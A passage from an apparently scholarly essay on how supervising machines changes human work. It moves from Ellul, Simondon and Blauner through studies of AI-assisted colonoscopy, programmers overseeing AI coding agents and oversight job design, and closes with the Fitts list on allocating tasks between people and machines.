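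The comparison with boxing does not support Ellul's account either. A boxer's manager throws no punches, but he chooses the opponent, negotiates the terms and can withdraw his fighter. These tasks count as planning and intervening in Thomas Sheridan's scheme. Most people who watch machines in factories have less control than the manager does.

Ellul could reply that a repairer only restores the machine to the operation somebody else chose. The repairer may succeed or fail, but he does not decide what the machine makes, how fast it runs or whether it should run. On this reading, people still do work that affects the outcome, but they no longer decide what the work is for. This claim is narrower than what Ellul wrote but much easier to defend. It also matches the third form of subordination, serving ends that one had no part in setting.

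Ellul had expected machines to replace the worker's effort soon, but in *The Technological System* (1977), in a passage that Commonweal quotes, he wrote that technological growth brings most workers harder and more exhausting work. He thought people were intoxicated with the idea of universal automation but would be stuck with work for a long time. He attributed the speed of this work to technology, not to the capitalist. Marx seems more convincing on this point, because a loom can also run slowly, and its owner sets the speed.

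### Determinism or sleepwalking

According to Elwell, academics usually accuse Ellul of technological determinism. Winner divides the strong form of this doctrine into two claims: that a society's technology is the basic condition of everything else in it, and that technological change is the most important cause of social change. Few thinkers defend both without reservation. Ellul comes close when he calls technique "the prime mover of all the rest".

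In his American foreword, Ellul answers the charge that he denies individual freedom. He says he is describing large groups and major trends, and that individual freedom is invisible at that level. He considers his forecast probable and names three events that could overturn it: a general war, an intervention by God, or enough people deciding to assert their freedom once they understand the threat. Everything will happen as he describes only if each person gives up responsibility for values and settles for a comfortable, well-adapted life. He thinks people win freedom by recognizing a necessity and overcoming it.

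This answer clears Ellul of fatalism but leaves a difficulty. He says that individuals' actions currently have no influence on social mechanisms, yet he calls on individuals to resist. He can hold both views only if many individuals acting together become a social force. In that case his sociology should include laws and movements, but he leaves them out because he thinks they offer nothing to analyse. He could have analysed the laws that had shortened the working day in the mills, for example.

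Hanks and Hanks consider a similar objection, based on the American clean-air and clean-water laws, and defend Ellul by distinguishing single technologies from the whole. People can stop or redirect a particular technology, they argue, but they do so within a larger tendency that nobody controls. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, reports that participants at a conference to which Ellul sent an essay were already arguing about this claim. The claim is hard to refute because every successful reform counts as a local exception. It would be more informative if Ellul had named an ordinary event, short of a world war or an act of God, that would count against it.

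One of Hanks and Hanks's examples suggests a different explanation. By their account, Japan's rulers suppressed firearms while the country was isolated and took them up again in the nineteenth century, when foreign powers became a threat. Hanks and Hanks see a technical tendency reasserting itself, but one could equally say that military competition was absent and then returned. The difference matters in practice because no one can make an agreement with technique as Ellul describes it. Competitors can sometimes agree on a limit, or a government can impose one on all of them, as Parliament did with the hours of work.

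Winner takes Ellul more seriously than most critics do, but still finds a good deal wrong with his account. He says Ellul treats science and technique as a single thing and imagines that knowledge accumulates in a straight line, whereas historians find turmoil and changes of direction. Winner adds that Ellul neglects the difference between making a discovery and putting it to use. He keeps the conditional claim that techniques will go on multiplying as long as people everywhere want new ones, organized groups work on them, and existing techniques supply the parts. All of these conditions hold in modern societies, though none is a law of nature.

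Winner thinks that many scientists have felt this momentum. The physicist Werner Heisenberg recalled telling other German scientists whom the Allies were holding prisoner, after the bombing of Hiroshima, that if Otto Hahn had not discovered uranium fission, somebody else would have done so a few years later, and that the individual is replaceable. His account is evidence of a feeling, and it calls for some caution because he wrote the conversation down from memory. He had also worked on uranium for the German government, so he had reasons to find the bomb unavoidable.

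Winner prefers to call the general condition "somnambulism", or sleepwalking, rather than determinism. People adopt technical systems piece by piece, without the debate a law would receive, and the systems then govern their lives much as laws do. This describes the watcher's situation better than Ellul's talk of inevitability. When a manager allows the clerk in the benefits office one minute for each file, he in effect makes a rule that the clerk will not overrule the computer, though nobody voted on it and he may not have noticed that he was making one.

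Winner's remedy is to disconnect a system temporarily, by agreement and without endangering anyone, and study what people can no longer do without it. He calls this epistemological Luddism, after the English textile workers who broke machines, though he wants to take things apart to learn from them, not to destroy them. He expects some chaos. At the chemical plant, such a trial would show whether the night operator could still run a batch by hand, which can't be determined from her job title and training certificate.

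Winner thinks much of the trouble comes from picturing the machine as a slave. The philosopher G. W. F. Hegel argued that a master comes to depend on his slave, while the slave, who works directly on the material world, gains an independence that the master lacks. If people think of machines as slaves, they should expect the same reversal.

### The conductor among the machines

The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon rejected that picture four years after Ellul's book appeared. In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), he says that modern culture holds two contradictory views of the machine. It treats machines as mere lumps of useful matter, but it also fears them as robots with hostile intentions. People then try to keep the machine enslaved so that it will not rebel. He thinks the robot is an imaginary being, no more a machine than a statue is a living person.

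Simondon traces the confusion to a mistaken belief among admirers of machines that the more automatic a machine is, the more perfect it must be. He considers automatism "a fairly low degree of technical perfection", because designers have to give up many of a machine's possible uses to make it automatic. For example, a machine that sells three kinds of ticket without help cannot serve a passenger who needs a fourth. He says factories automate more for economic or social reasons than for technical ones.

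A better machine has what Simondon calls a margin of indetermination. The designer leaves part of how it works open, so that information from outside can change what it does. Simondon's example is the electronic calculator of the 1950s. Because a programmer could switch its circuits in many ways, the same machine could work out cube roots or translate a simple text. The margin also lets a group of these "open" machines, as Simondon calls them, exchange information and work together, and he thinks the group needs a person to interpret each machine to the others.

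Simondon compares this person to the conductor of an orchestra rather than "the supervisor of a squad of slaves". The conductor can direct the players only because he understands the piece as intensely as they do. He sets the tempo but adjusts it as he hears them play, and the players influence one another through him. The person likewise stands "among the machines that work with him". Sheridan's later image of a robot slave and its boss leaves out this responsiveness, because a boss who only gives orders has nothing to learn from a slave's performance.

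Simondon's account is the most serious rival to Ellul's, because it disputes the idea of technical perfection on which Ellul's argument depends. Ellul's technician regards variability as a defect and so removes people, who vary the most. Simondon holds that some variability makes a machine good, and that a person is needed to make use of that variability. His orchestra is also very unlike Ellul's surgical team, whose members already know every movement and do not need to talk.

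The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, however, because Simondon describes what machines could be, while Ellul describes what organizations do with them. Simondon says that industry automates for reasons that have little to do with technical quality. A factory owner may agree with him that automatism is a low degree of perfection and still order the automatic machine to save on wages. Ellul expected the most advanced techniques to be flexible and to leave people an impression of choice, which he thought somebody would have calculated in advance.

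Simondon's claim that open machines need a human coordinator has also become harder to defend. A margin of indetermination lets a machine take in information, but that information does not have to come from a person. One AI agent can now divide a task among others, read their results and change their instructions, which is much of the work Simondon assigned to the human conductor. People may still be needed to judge whether the result is worth having, but that role has more to do with purposes than with coordination.

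Simondon also sets a high standard for the person in this role, and he rules out most of the obvious candidates. A worker who spends every day at one machine cannot fill the role, because repetition dulls any awareness of how the machine works. Owners and managers see costs and output, and scientists see the application of a theory. He settles on an "organization engineer", a kind of sociologist or psychologist of machines who lives among them and takes responsibility for them. To train such people, he wants schools to teach the principles of machines to everyone. He thinks a child should know what self-regulation means as well as they know a mathematical theorem. *Introduction to Simondon* calls his programme a social pedagogy of technics, intended to bring technology back into culture.

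Besides knowledge, the person needs authority to rearrange the machines, time to understand them, and machines that the manufacturer allows people to open and alter. Without that authority, the person is like a conductor who can hear a wrong note but has no right to stop the rehearsal, and so can only listen. Simondon says much more about education than about these conditions, which an employer usually controls.

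Parts of the job do exist. The engineer who starts up a new chemical plant connects its control loops, watches how each disturbs the others and adjusts them until they work together. She knows the machines from the inside and can change them. But she leaves once the plant runs smoothly, and the night operator takes over with a list of alarms and a few settings the operator may change. Simondon called his conductor a permanent organizer, but in most plants the organizing ends after startup and the watching continues.

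A programmer who directs several AI coding agents may come closer to being a conductor. He divides the work, reads what each agent produces, and changes his plan when one of them finds a problem. He can follow the code, though not the workings of the model that wrote it. How much he directs the work also depends on his employer. If he has to approve so many changes a day that he can only skim them, he is in the same position as the clerk with one minute for each file.

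Even a well-placed conductor does not always choose the piece. He interprets somebody else's score, often in a programme that the orchestra's management has approved, so he may still serve ends that he did not set. An orchestra of eighty players also has only one conductor. If machines replace the players, Simondon's ideal offers a good position to one person but little guidance on what the other eighty should do.

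## What supervising machines does to skill and to the worker

The Austrian philosopher Günther Anders described a job much like the night operator's in the second volume of *The Obsolescence of Man* (1980). The overseer in an automated factory sits in a chair, which he may not be allowed to leave, and attends to every signal. He hopes he will not have to do anything, but at other moments he secretly hopes for an incident so that he can feel he is doing something.

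Anders thought overseeing a machine was neither work nor leisure. A potter pictures the finished pot and sees it take shape. A pianist makes nothing that lasts, but playing is a purpose in itself. The overseer has neither satisfaction, because his concern is whether the machine runs smoothly, whatever it produces, and nobody would watch a dial for its own sake. The job takes so little effort that he cannot enjoy exerting himself, yet he cannot rest either. Anders compared such workers to men on emergency relief in Depression-era Germany, who dug holes knowing that the next shift would fill them in.

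In *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, Fuchs lists exaggeration among Anders's methods, and Anders gives no interviews or figures to show how overseers feel. Like overseers, firefighters spend much of their time waiting for something they hope will not happen, though some probably long for a fire. Few people would call a firefighter's job empty, because firefighters know what the waiting is for and do skilled work when the alarm sounds. Waiting alone doesn't make a job bad. How much the watcher understands and what she can do when something happens seem to matter more.

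### Responsibility in place of craft

In *Alienation and freedom*, the American sociologist Robert Blauner (1964) took a far more hopeful view of watching machines. He compared how alienated printers, textile workers, car workers and chemical operators were. Alienation, a term he took from the young Marx, is roughly a worker's separation from the work, its product and other people. Blauner divided it into powerlessness, meaninglessness, isolation and self-estrangement.

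Alienation rose and then fell as the technology advanced. Printers, who still practised a craft, had little alienation. Textile workers minding machines had more, and car workers on the assembly line had the most. Chemical operators, whose plant ran as one continuous process, again had little. An operator walked round his section of the plant, read the instruments and decided whether a drifting pressure mattered. Nobody set his pace from minute to minute, and he could see how his section fitted into the whole. Blauner thought responsibility had replaced manual skill as the source of the job's dignity. According to *Measuring Detachment and Discontent*, a history of such research, he concluded that full automation could restore control, purpose, belonging and selfhood.

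Graham Knight describes the wider theory behind this hope. Mechanization had split work into small, repetitive tasks. Automation would recombine those tasks inside the machine, and the manual worker would become a technical supervisor.

Blauner's conclusion went further than his evidence. Many of his figures came from a 1947 survey of about 3,000 factory workers by the pollster Elmo Roper, and he added interviews at a chemical plant in California. Jon Shepard tested the idea more directly by comparing craftsmen and assembly-line workers in the car industry with people who monitored oil refineries, and his results broadly supported Blauner. *Alienation And Factory Workers*, a review in the magazine Dissent, accepted that refinery workers were less alienated than common sense would suggest, but objected that Blauner came close to treating alienation as a matter of job satisfaction. The objection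 is serious because a worker can be content in her job and still have no say in what the plant makes or how many people run it.

Later research also cast doubt on the link between the technology and the worker's experience. In the 1970s, the sociologist Duncan Gallie compared two British and two French oil refineries that belonged to the same company and used similar equipment. The French workers resented their managers much more than the British did, and Gallie traced the difference to how managers and unions dealt with each other. In the same decade, Theo Nichols and Huw Beynon studied a British chemical company where many of the men spent their shifts filling and lifting bags of fertilizer instead of working in a control room. Automated plants do create jobs like the one Blauner described, but they also create much worse ones, such as bagging fertilizer.

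### Skill that rises and then falls

James Bright of Harvard Business School doubted that automation made workers more skilled. He studied thirteen highly automated American plants, and in *Automation and Management* (1958) he ranked machinery on seventeen levels, from the bare hand to a machine that anticipates the action required and adjusts itself. For each level, he considered what the operator still contributed, including effort, dexterity, knowledge, judgement and responsibility.

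Bright found that the demand for skill generally rose over the early levels of mechanization and fell over the later ones. A metalworker using a file, for example, needs a steady hand. Guiding a powered lathe takes more skill, because he has to choose speeds and know how each steel behaves, and a slip can ruin an expensive part. Once the lathe runs through a fixed cycle by itself, he loads it and checks the pieces. When it also measures each piece and corrects its own cutting tool, he has little to do except notice that it has stopped. Managers who told Bright that automation had upgraded their workforce had often confused the sophistication of the machine with that of its operator.

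Bright had no scale for measuring skill, so he drew his curve from observation and judgement. The curve mainly concerns operators. Some plants did need better electricians and repairers, though fewer than he had expected. His finding about what a job demands is compatible with Blauner's about how it feels, because a job can demand less of a worker and still be more pleasant than the one it replaced.

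Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, used Bright's curve as evidence for the deskilling thesis of *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. He argued that employers separate the planning of work from its execution. If one craftsman does both, the employer has to pay a craftsman's wage for all of it. Once the planning moves to an office, the employer can hire lower-paid workers for the rest, and none of them knows enough to run the work without the employer.

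Braverman's best example is the numerically controlled machine tool, which follows instructions on a punched tape. A machinist used to read the drawing and work out how to cut the part. With numerical control, a programmer made those decisions in an office, and the machinist loaded the metal and watched. Braverman pointed out that the machine didn't require this division, because a machinist could learn to write the program. He also distrusted official statistics that showed skill rising. American census-takers counted machine operators as semi-skilled and most other manual workers as unskilled, so a truck driver ranked above someone who had driven a team of horses, although driving horses takes years to learn.

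Braverman chose not to study what workers thought of their jobs. His critics complained that he also neglected how workers resisted, and that he mistook Frederick Taylor's programme for a description of what managers had achieved. When the sociologist Kenneth Spenner reviewed the American evidence in the 1980s, he found that some occupations had lost skill and others had gained it, with little net change. Deskilling is therefore better understood as something employers often have reason to do than as a law. Braverman's point about the machine tool still holds despite this criticism, and it implies that the same machine could have a skilled or an unskilled supervisor.

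### Who gets the information

Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard, observed that choice in American pulp and paper mills and reported it in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Operators had judged the pulp by its feel, look and smell. When the mills brought in computers, the operators moved to a control room, where the same process appeared as numbers on a screen. Zuboff calls what they lost action-centred skill, a bodily skill that people often cannot put into words. They now needed intellective skill, her term for the ability to work out from the numbers what was going on in the pipes. Many did not trust the numbers at first, because they could no longer squeeze the pulp to check.

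A computer that runs a process also records it, and Zuboff coined the verb "informate" for this. Managers can keep the record to themselves and leave operators to respond to alarms, or they can share it and train operators to interpret it. In one mill, a new system showed the operators of a paper machine how much their decisions cost in materials and energy. They used this information to run the machine more cheaply, and some managers began to worry that they would have little left to manage. Zuboff found that such worries often led managers to withhold the information or the authority to use it.

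Her evidence comes from long interviews in a small number of workplaces, so it cannot show how common either outcome was, but it explains how Blauner and Braverman could both find support for their views in automated plants. It also suggests that information is of limited use without authority. If an operator can see that a setting wastes steam but needs a manager's signature to change it, she learns mainly how little authority she has.

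Thomas Sheridan was less optimistic about the job than Blauner. He warned that operators may grow dependent on the machine and give up responsibility for it, and in *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992) he listed other ways the job can alienate people. They may lose their jobs or fear losing them. Those who remain may sit alone at a screen, far from the product, while the skills they were proud of fall out of use. The scale of what they control may intimidate them. If they don't understand the technology, they may come to see it as a kind of magic and feel that they contribute nothing. Sheridan meant these as hazards for designers to watch for, not as measured effects. Several are the reverse of what Blauner saw in the chemical plant, where the operator walked about and knew what his section was for. A designer who puts every instrument on one screen in a distant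 room unintentionally removes some of those advantages.

### Endoscopists without their AI

A study of Polish doctors provides rare evidence of what people can still do when the machine is off. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The doctor still steers and decides, so this is a shared search rather than pure supervision. It is still a good test of deskilling because the software takes over part of a skill the doctor has practised for years.

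Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that had introduced AI software in late 2021. The software was then on or off depending on the day, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

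Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and searched less carefully without it. But nobody assigned patients at random to the earlier or the later period, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might find less, whether or not they had used AI. Even with the software switched on, the detection rate in those months was 25.3 per cent, also below the earlier rate. Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, since the fall was largest in the centres that had started with the highest rates.

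*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling. A trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since tested for it and found none. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted how many found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

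| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors, all experienced (adenomas of any size) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian doctors, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian doctors, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more while the software was on. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors found less after the removal than before the software was introduced and five found more, which looks more like chance than a general decline. But some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

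Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the Polish doctors could still see an adenoma but had fallen into a habit of looking less hard, which they could probably break. The results may also differ because the researchers counted different things. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the doctors may have been missing mainly smaller growths, many of which the Norwegian measure would have left out.

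Both studies followed doctors who had learned the skill before they used the software, or had at least done a hundred colonoscopies. The effect on beginners could be better or worse. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI did better colonoscopies later, but they studied only six doctors.

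### Programmers who direct agents

Programmers are moving from making to supervising faster than perhaps any other occupation. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later, and 95 answered both times. By the second survey, 82 per cent said they spent less time writing code. Effort had shifted towards checking, and Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing the AI, judging its output and correcting it.

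*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) describes a paradox in which engineers feel productive while their experience of the work erodes. "Erodes" is a strong word for its figures. On a five-point scale where three means no change, the average rating of AI's effect on flow, the state of being absorbed in a task, fell from 3.57 to 3.35, and the rating for mental effort fell from 3.75 to 3.56. On average, the engineers therefore still thought that AI had improved both. However, the share who said that AI had made at least one aspect of their experience worse rose from 14 to 27 per cent.

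Mali and colleagues asked 48 people, mostly software engineers, to rate 26 activities and experiences with and without AI. With AI, they reported less deep focus, less control over the code and its design, fewer technical conversations with colleagues and more switching between tasks. The differences were larger among people with at least five years' experience. Several of these complaints resemble Blauner's powerlessness and isolation. But the sample is small, and the experienced programmers had to compare their present work with earlier work, which they may remember as better than it was.

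*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, from August and September 2026, of 203 developers who use agents that act by themselves. Agents had reduced the workload of 83 per cent and made coding more enjoyable for 72 per cent. Yet 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervisory activities, such as reviewing code they had not written, as very or extremely demanding. Half of the developers reported both a lighter workload and this heavy mental demand. About a quarter agreed that agents had made coding more enjoyable but had also reduced their satisfaction with the work. One developer wrote that reviewing code instead of writing it changes how fatigue feels over a long week.

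Unlike Anders's watchman, who had too little to do, these programmers may have too much to understand, because agents produce code so quickly. Half of the developers admitted to sometimes approving code they only partly understood because rewriting it would have taken too long, and 46 per cent worried about being blamed for such code. Those who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to approve code in this way. The survey cannot show which causes which, and its participants were volunteers.

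Experienced programmers who keep control of the planning seem to like the work best. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that they rated their enjoyment of coding with agents, compared with coding without them, at 5.11 out of 6 on average. They preferred working alongside an agent to handing it the whole job. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 developers, reports that they do much of their supervising before the agent starts. They write standing instructions, list files the agent must never delete, draft a plan with it and break the task into pieces small enough to test. In Sheridan's terms, they plan and teach as well as monitor. But one had to ask another team to set up the agent and did not choose the model, so he supervised a tool he could not configure. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology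 company as the researchers, so these habits may be less common elsewhere.

*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) expects engineers to take on more responsibility for designing the process in which agents work, which is close to Blauner's hope for the chemical operator. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) suggests that this responsibility may go mainly to senior engineers, who review the architecture and make sure the parts fit together. Senior engineers learned to judge code largely by writing it, but their juniors now write less. If juniors cannot learn to judge code in some other way, the occupation could lose this skill even if no individual engineer forgets it.

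### Oversight as a job

Work psychologists have begun to ask what would make overseeing AI a good job. They often use the SMART model, which holds that good work is stimulating, gives a sense of mastery, allows autonomy, connects people with others and makes tolerable demands. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people who had experience marking student tests to oversee an AI that marked such tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Most began by re-marking every answer themselves, but found this frustrating and inefficient. Some felt useless, bored or tired. One participant decided to look for students whom the AI might have wrongly failed, and enjoyed the task more than the rest of their group did because it had a purpose.

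*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months, because a single session cannot show how oversight work wears on people. Besides their usual teaching and marking, the tutors had to read at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and comment on the assistant's behaviour. They had plenty of freedom and the load was manageable, but they found the reading repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

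After two months, the researchers changed the software. They added a filter that let the tutors choose which conversations to read, which most of them liked, and a shared page for interesting cases, which gave them some sense of community. The tutors could also send messages to students. They still doubted whether their work mattered, because the project used their comments to change the assistant's behaviour only once. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect the assistant. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot make up for overseers' work having no effect on what the system does next.

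Eight tutors at one university are a small basis for a general rule, and oversight was a minor part of a job they otherwise liked. Someone who did nothing else might tolerate it less well. Still, the tutors' complaint matches what Zuboff found in the mills, where information helped operators most when they could act on it. Their experience is also a partial reply to Anders, because it suggests that watching can be satisfying when the watcher believes it has an effect. One tutor called giving feedback on the AI's mistakes "empowering" and "a dopamine hit".

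### Controllers or reverse centaurs

The quality of such jobs will matter a great deal if many people end up in them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor forecast that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They compare this with industrialization, when machines took over physical tasks and people moved to operating and monitoring the machines. By control they mean specifying what the AI should do, auditing it and limiting what it can access, as well as monitoring it. They expect companies to keep people in these roles because AI without adequate control would make too many expensive mistakes.

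This forecast assumes that people will remain better or cheaper controllers than other machines. So far they seem to be, at least in programming. Only 12 per cent of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed relied on another AI tool to review an agent's code. That could change quickly, because programmers can also have an agent check code.

The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow doubts that the people who remain will control much. Chess players call a person who plays with a computer's help a centaur, after the creature with a human head on a horse's body. Doctorow's "reverse centaur" is a person who serves as the machine's assistant. One of his examples is a delivery driver whose van has cameras that watch his eyes and report him for looking the wrong way. The driver is there because the van cannot yet carry a parcel to the door. He works at the machine's pace and under its supervision,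 so he is more like Ure's machine minder than Blauner's operator.

Doctorow also imagines a hospital that buys AI to read scans. It could keep all its radiologists and use the AI for a second opinion, which would catch more tumours but cost more. He expects the hospital to dismiss most of the radiologists instead and tell the rest to approve the AI's readings, because employers buy such systems to save on wages. The radiologists who stay would take the blame for whatever the AI missed.

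Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that some employers will behave like this but still expect errors, lawsuits and regulation to make it unprofitable. They may be right where mistakes are obvious and expensive. But a missed tumour may not be discovered for years, and by then the hospital has saved the wages. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, one developer said that the AI added more work than it solved, and that "we are very pressured to use it". This single remark shows only that both kinds of job can exist within the same occupation.

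Whether a supervisor is a controller or a reverse centaur depends heavily on how many supervisors the employer pays for. Suppose ten radiologists together read 500 scans a day. If the hospital keeps one to check the AI, she has just under a minute for each scan in an eight-hour day, about as long as the benefits clerk has for each file. If it keeps five, they have nearly five minutes for each scan, but the hospital saves five salaries instead of nine.

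## How designers divided tasks between people and machines

Engineers call the choice of which tasks go to people and which to machines function allocation. A hospital, for example, needs to know which parts of reading a scan a machine will do before it decides how many radiologists to keep. Function allocation also largely determines what kind of supervisor a system will have. The designer of a chemical plant can have a computer hold the reactor at its temperature while the night operator watches, or have the operator control the reactor herself by working the valve, with a computer plotting the readings to help her.

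The most famous attempt to make this choice scientifically came from American air traffic control. In 1950, the government board planning a new control system paid for a study by ten psychologists, edited by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) contains 84 pages of problems and proposals for research, but later designers mostly remembered one page.

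### The list and the argument around it

That page compares people with the machines of 1951. People seemed better at detecting very faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, and exercising judgement. They could also store a great deal of information for years, recall the relevant part, and reason inductively, from examples to a general rule. Machines seemed better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, doing many things at once, and reasoning deductively, which included calculation. They could also store information briefly and then erase it completely.

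Designers usually inferred from the list that they should automate what machines do better and give people the rest. Fitts and colleagues came close to this rule when they wrote that anyone who decides to build a machine for an operation has usually already decided that it will do the job better, faster or more reliably than a person. But they added that designers had few rules for making that decision, and their first recommendation was research to find some. They warned that nobody could foresee what engineers might build later. They also wanted designers to consider cost, training and the loss of skill, since a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may fly less well by hand.

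Fitts and his colleagues gave their most emphatic advice about monitoring, which appears in neither column of the list. They considered four arrangements: machines could do everything, machines could do everything while people monitored them, people could perform certain critical functions in a mostly automatic system, or people could keep most of the control with help from better displays and computers. They thought the second would often work badly. A controller who has to take over in an emergency must know where the aircraft are and what they have just been doing, so he has to follow the traffic closely even when the machine is handling it. But monitoring leaves him with little to do for long periods, which makes people bored and inattentive, as Norman Mackworth's experiments on watchkeeping had suggested. They concluded that people's tasks should be active and interesting in themselves.

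They proposed that machines should monitor people instead. On the railways, people kept the trains moving while automatic equipment did most of the guarding against collisions. Similarly, a machine could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The machine would check the controller's work, reversing the arrangement in Andrew Ure's mills, where a child checked the machine's work.

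Fitts and colleagues were less sure of all this than they sometimes sounded. They called their conclusions about active work well supported, but also listed the claim that people cannot monitor efficiently as a hypothesis to test in power stations and military lookout posts. Some of their comparisons rested on informed opinion, such as the belief that human telephone operators would have got some calls through in disasters that stopped automatic exchanges completely. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the study, expected readers to dispute the claim about monitoring.

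Viteles wrote in his foreword that for most of the century psychologists had selected and trained people to suit existing equipment. He welcomed the newer principle that "machines should be made for men; not men forcibly adapted to machines." The older practice, which Jacques Ellul was describing in the same years, continued alongside the new one. An air force could, for example, redesign an altimeter and still reject the pilots who blacked out.

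### Keeping aircraft apart by the list

Suppose a designer uses the list to divide the task of keeping aircraft apart, which is one part of an air traffic controller's job. Any two aircraft must stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. With twenty aircraft in her area, the controller has 190 pairs to consider.

The designer has the machine hold each aircraft's latest position and erase it when the aircraft leaves, because the task needs only brief storage. The machine also projects the tracks forward and checks every pair for conflicts, since this involves calculation and doing many things at once. The controller decides what to do about a conflict because that takes judgement. For example, the aircraft that would be easier to turn may be short of fuel. She also deals with the pilot whose radio fails, since no procedure covers everything he might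 do and she has to improvise.

Together these choices make a bad job, though each looks sensible by itself. The controller used to know the traffic because she followed the aircraft's positions and compared the pairs herself. Now she learns about two aircraft only when the machine reports a conflict between them, and she has to decide what to do without knowing what the aircraft around them are doing. The designer left the decision to her because people have good judgement, but her judgement depended on the work that the machine now does. When there are no conflicts, her only task is to monitor the machine, which is the job Fitts and colleagues advised against.

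The designer also has to describe a task before looking it up in the list, and the description can decide whether the task goes to a person or a machine. Predicting a conflict between aircraft is calculation if they fly straight. But if three pilots have just turned left around a storm, an experienced controller expects the fourth to turn left as well, and predicting a conflict looks like perceiving a pattern.

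The new system adds a task that nobody allocated. The machine will raise some false alarms, for example about a pilot who is about to level off, and the controller has to work out which alarms are real. She did not have to do this when she found the conflicts herself.

Planners still reason much as the list suggests. Hollnagel (2023) quotes the 2015 master plan for European air traffic management, in which controllers would concentrate on tasks where human cognitive skills add value. This is a reasonable aim, but even if human skills add value to each task, a controller may be unable to do the tasks together or to stay awake between them.

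### Objections to the comparison

The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that the Fitts list had failed because it compared things that are not comparable. He began with a complaint by two experienced colleagues that ten years of research had produced no adequate method for allocating functions. According to de Winter and Dodou's *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011), he granted that the facts in every version of the list were correct.

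Jordan objected that to compare a controller with a computer, a designer has to describe both in the same engineering terms, such as speed, accuracy and capacity. Once somebody has described a person's work that exactly, an engineer can generally build a machine to do it, probably better. A designer who keeps comparing will therefore end up leaving the person out of the design. Jordan thought that people and machines complement each other, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible, so designers should ask how to combine them.

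Fitts had seen the same difficulty a year earlier. He wrote that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could presumably use that model to build a machine that does the same thing. By that reasoning, the human column of his list contained the functions that psychology had not yet explained. In the same article he called the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

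De Winter and Dodou reply to Jordan that the list does not reduce people to machines, because it credits people with abilities that nobody can describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. This reply is weaker now that engineers train programs on examples, because some of these programs do things that nobody could have written down as a procedure, such as recognizing a face. Machines can therefore take over a task without anyone having explained how people do it, so Jordan's fear that comparing people with machines leads designers to remove people looks stronger than it did in 1963.

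Jordan's alternative is less useful when a designer has to make a particular choice. A driver and a car complement each other, and nobody asks which is better at travelling. But an engineer who fits automatic brakes has to decide whether the car should stop for a pedestrian before the driver has reacted, and the obvious way to start is to compare how fast each can respond.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, attacked the idea that a designer can move a task from a person to a machine without changing the rest of the person's work. ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argued that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. When a designer automates a task that people do badly, people acquire new strengths and weaknesses that the designer may not expect, as with the controller's false alarms.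 Arndt, in *Task Allocation and Automation in Design and Operation of Man-Machine Systems*, adds that the new tasks in aircraft cockpits are typically monitoring, fault detection and management, to which people are not well suited.

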